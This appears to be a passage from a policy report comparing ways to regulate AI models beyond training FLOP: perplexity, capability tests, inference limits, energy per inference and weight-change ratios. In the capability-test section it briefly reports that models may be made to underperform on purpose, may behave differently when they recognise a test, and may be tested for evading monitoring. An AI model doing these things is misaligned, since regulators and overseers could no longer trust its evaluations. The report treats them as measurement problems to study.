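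Scores also depend on the test text. OpenAI used code from its own internal codebase, which suits models meant for programming, but it concedes in its post that such text is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Microsoft could compare its model directly only because the model uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use the test set. Developers could train on a standard test text if a regulator published it, but they could not check their own scores if the regulator kept it secret. The researcher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, suspects that the recent acceleration is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI says that its held-out data are limited.

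Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, though it must be above zero because some of any text is unpredictable. If the floor for OpenAI's data were 0.60, a drop from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove a fifth of the avoidable loss, while a drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. The same 0.08 drop would then represent very different gains in skill. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers also say that a low score does not prove that a model's answers are accurate.

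Most of these faults have technical fixes, such as a shared test and a common unit. Even with those fixes, perplexity would still not reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit would need a second measure for that. Pachocki refers to "perplexity and other measurements" in his proposal but doesn't name the others.

### Testing what models can do

A capability test measures how well a model performs a set of tasks. The result does not depend on the chip or the number of operations, and it includes the effects of every stage of training. Of these measures, it is the closest to what regulators want to know.

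The AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The criteria in the Act's annex include the number of weights, the quality of the data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission could therefore designate a capable model trained on neuromorphic chips even if the model's FLOP total were zero, provided it counted as a general-purpose model. But the Commission would have to notice the model first, whereas developers must come forward when their models cross the threshold.

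Tests also become less useful as models improve. Lee explains that METR can find a model's limit only if the model fails some tasks. If a law set a threshold at tasks that take a person 10 hours, regulators could not tell from METR's range of 5 to 66 hours which side Claude Opus 4.6 was on. The tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of the work people do, where the goal changes and colleagues disagree about whether the result is good. Developers might make a model do badly on purpose. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI expects them to get better at recognising tests.

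Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants American law to require testing by government agencies or licensed independent bodies, with power to block a release, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Companies would also have to assess the risks before each training run and before using a model internally. Assessing risks before training would help with the timing problem, since tests can't begin until there is a model to test. Kaplan's alternatives to a loss limit, as IT之家 reports them, include benchmarks run after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company.

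All of these measures require access to the model, and several require the developer's cooperation. They would work better in the EU or the United States than under a treaty whose members distrust each other. They would also need to be repeated for a chip that keeps learning after the test.

### Limits on running models

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code all leave out inference. A developer could train with far fewer operations and make up the difference with repeated attempts and long chains of reasoning. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that takes 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass takes only 10^24 in one that reasons at length.

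An inference rule would need its own unit, because the training thresholds don't carry over. A model with 100 billion active weights uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If it writes a 10,000-token answer a thousand times and keeps the best, it uses 2 × 10^18 FLOP, one five-millionth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. A whole service could generate 50 trillion tokens before reaching that threshold, or about 1,400 a day for a year for each of 100 million users. A cap on a service's total would therefore pick out popular services, and a cap per answer would have to be far below the training threshold.

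Counting tokens would avoid most of the hardware problem, because a token is the same unit on an H100, on NorthPole or on a chip with the model built in. Providers already count tokens for billing. But token counts measure work fairly only across models of similar size, so a rule would have to multiply tokens by the number of active weights, which companies rarely disclose. Users could also divide one task among many accounts to stay under a threshold.

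Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference. The technology needed for 15 of them is in commercial use, though this rating covers only whether the components exist. Ansari judges none of the 20 adequate against a state that runs its own models and wants to cheat. Users who can fine-tune a model can remove any safeguards inside it. A second rater scored seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic on the other two, so the ratings are reasonable but could be slightly generous.

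Ansari's ratings assume that a commercial provider runs the model. That assumption fails for the hardware that a count of accelerators is most likely to miss, such as a consumer graphics card that can run a 27-billion-weight ternary model at home.

### What energy per inference measures

Kashif and colleagues suggest two replacements for FLOP on neuromorphic chips. The first would require manufacturers of chips for small devices to publish how many joules each chip uses per output on a standard test. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they put Intel's Loihi 2 at about 0.0025 millijoules per digit and GPUs of similar accuracy at 10 to 30 millijoules, 4,000 to 12,000 times as much.

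The example also shows that energy use does not indicate capability. The chips recognise digits about equally well, but their energy use differs by a factor of thousands. Among language models, the 24-chip Loihi 2 system used far more energy per token than Taalas's HC1 while running a much weaker model. A regulator who treated high energy use as a sign of capability would rank these two systems in the wrong order, and one who treated low energy use as a sign of capability would overrate the low-energy digit-recognition chip.

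Energy per output also varies with load for the same model, as IBM's tests of an H100 with one request and with 16 showed. A rule would have to specify the load as well as the test.

Energy per inference determines how much output a given supply of power can produce. With 1 kilowatt, hardware at HC1's efficiency could generate about 83,000 tokens per second, and hardware at the Loihi system's efficiency about 2,500. A government could use this to estimate how many AI agents a building could run, as long as it already knows from a capability test what each agent can do. Kashif and colleagues also mention energy ceilings built into the hardware. Such a ceiling would limit a chip's work without anyone counting operations, but each gain in efficiency would let the chip do more under the same ceiling.

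### How many weights change in use

Their other metric follows learning. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag when a learning rule changes a weight. The weight-change ratio is

WTR = ΔW_flags ÷ W_total

where ΔW_flags is the number of weights changed in a period and W_total is the number of connections. If a chip with a million connections changes 200 of them during 1,000 inferences, the ratio is 0.02%. If it changes 50,000 in the next 1,000, the ratio jumps to 5%, which could mean that the chip is adapting to new conditions or that someone has tampered with it. The operator could then restrict the system until somebody has checked it, without handing over the weights.

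This measure would help with a gap in the EU's rules, which count only the computation done before release. However, it is a poor guide to how much a system has learned. The flag records that a weight changed but not by how much, and a large ratio may come from random drift. A small change can also matter a great deal, as when a network in NeuroBench's speech test learned new words by storing one pattern for each.

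Low-precision weights complicate the ratio further. A training step in a binary network may change almost every latent weight but flip very few signs. A log of sign flips would show much less activity than a log of latent weight changes, so a rule would have to specify which of the two it covers.

The ratio is most useful for deciding when an authority should repeat a capability test. It depends on a log that hasn't been falsified, and a research chip may have no protected circuit to sign one.

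### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Well defined? | Observable by outsiders? | Tracks capability? | Survives new hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line relative to the largest run | As well as FLOP is | Only if developers report their totals | Roughly; misses efficient developers | Follows cheaper chips, but not a change in what counts as an operation |
| 10^25 FLOP for large developers | As well as FLOP is | Revenue yes, training compute mostly no | Works as a filter until algorithms improve much further | No better than today's thresholds |
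| Perplexity | Yes, with a shared test text and unit | With access to the base model | Pre-training only | Yes, for models that predict text |
| Capability tests and designation | Partly; results are noisy | With access to the finished model | Best of these, while the tests are hard enough | Yes, but chips that keep learning need new tests |
| Limits on inference | Tokens yes, "one task" no | Through cooperative providers | Partly | Yes if counted in tokens, no if counted in FLOP |
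| Energy per inference | Yes, for a fixed test and load | Yes, with a power meter | No; it measures efficiency | Applies to any chip, but each new design changes the figure |
| Weight-change ratio | Yes, once the rule says which weights | Only through the chip's own log | No; it shows when to test again | Only on chips that record weight changes |
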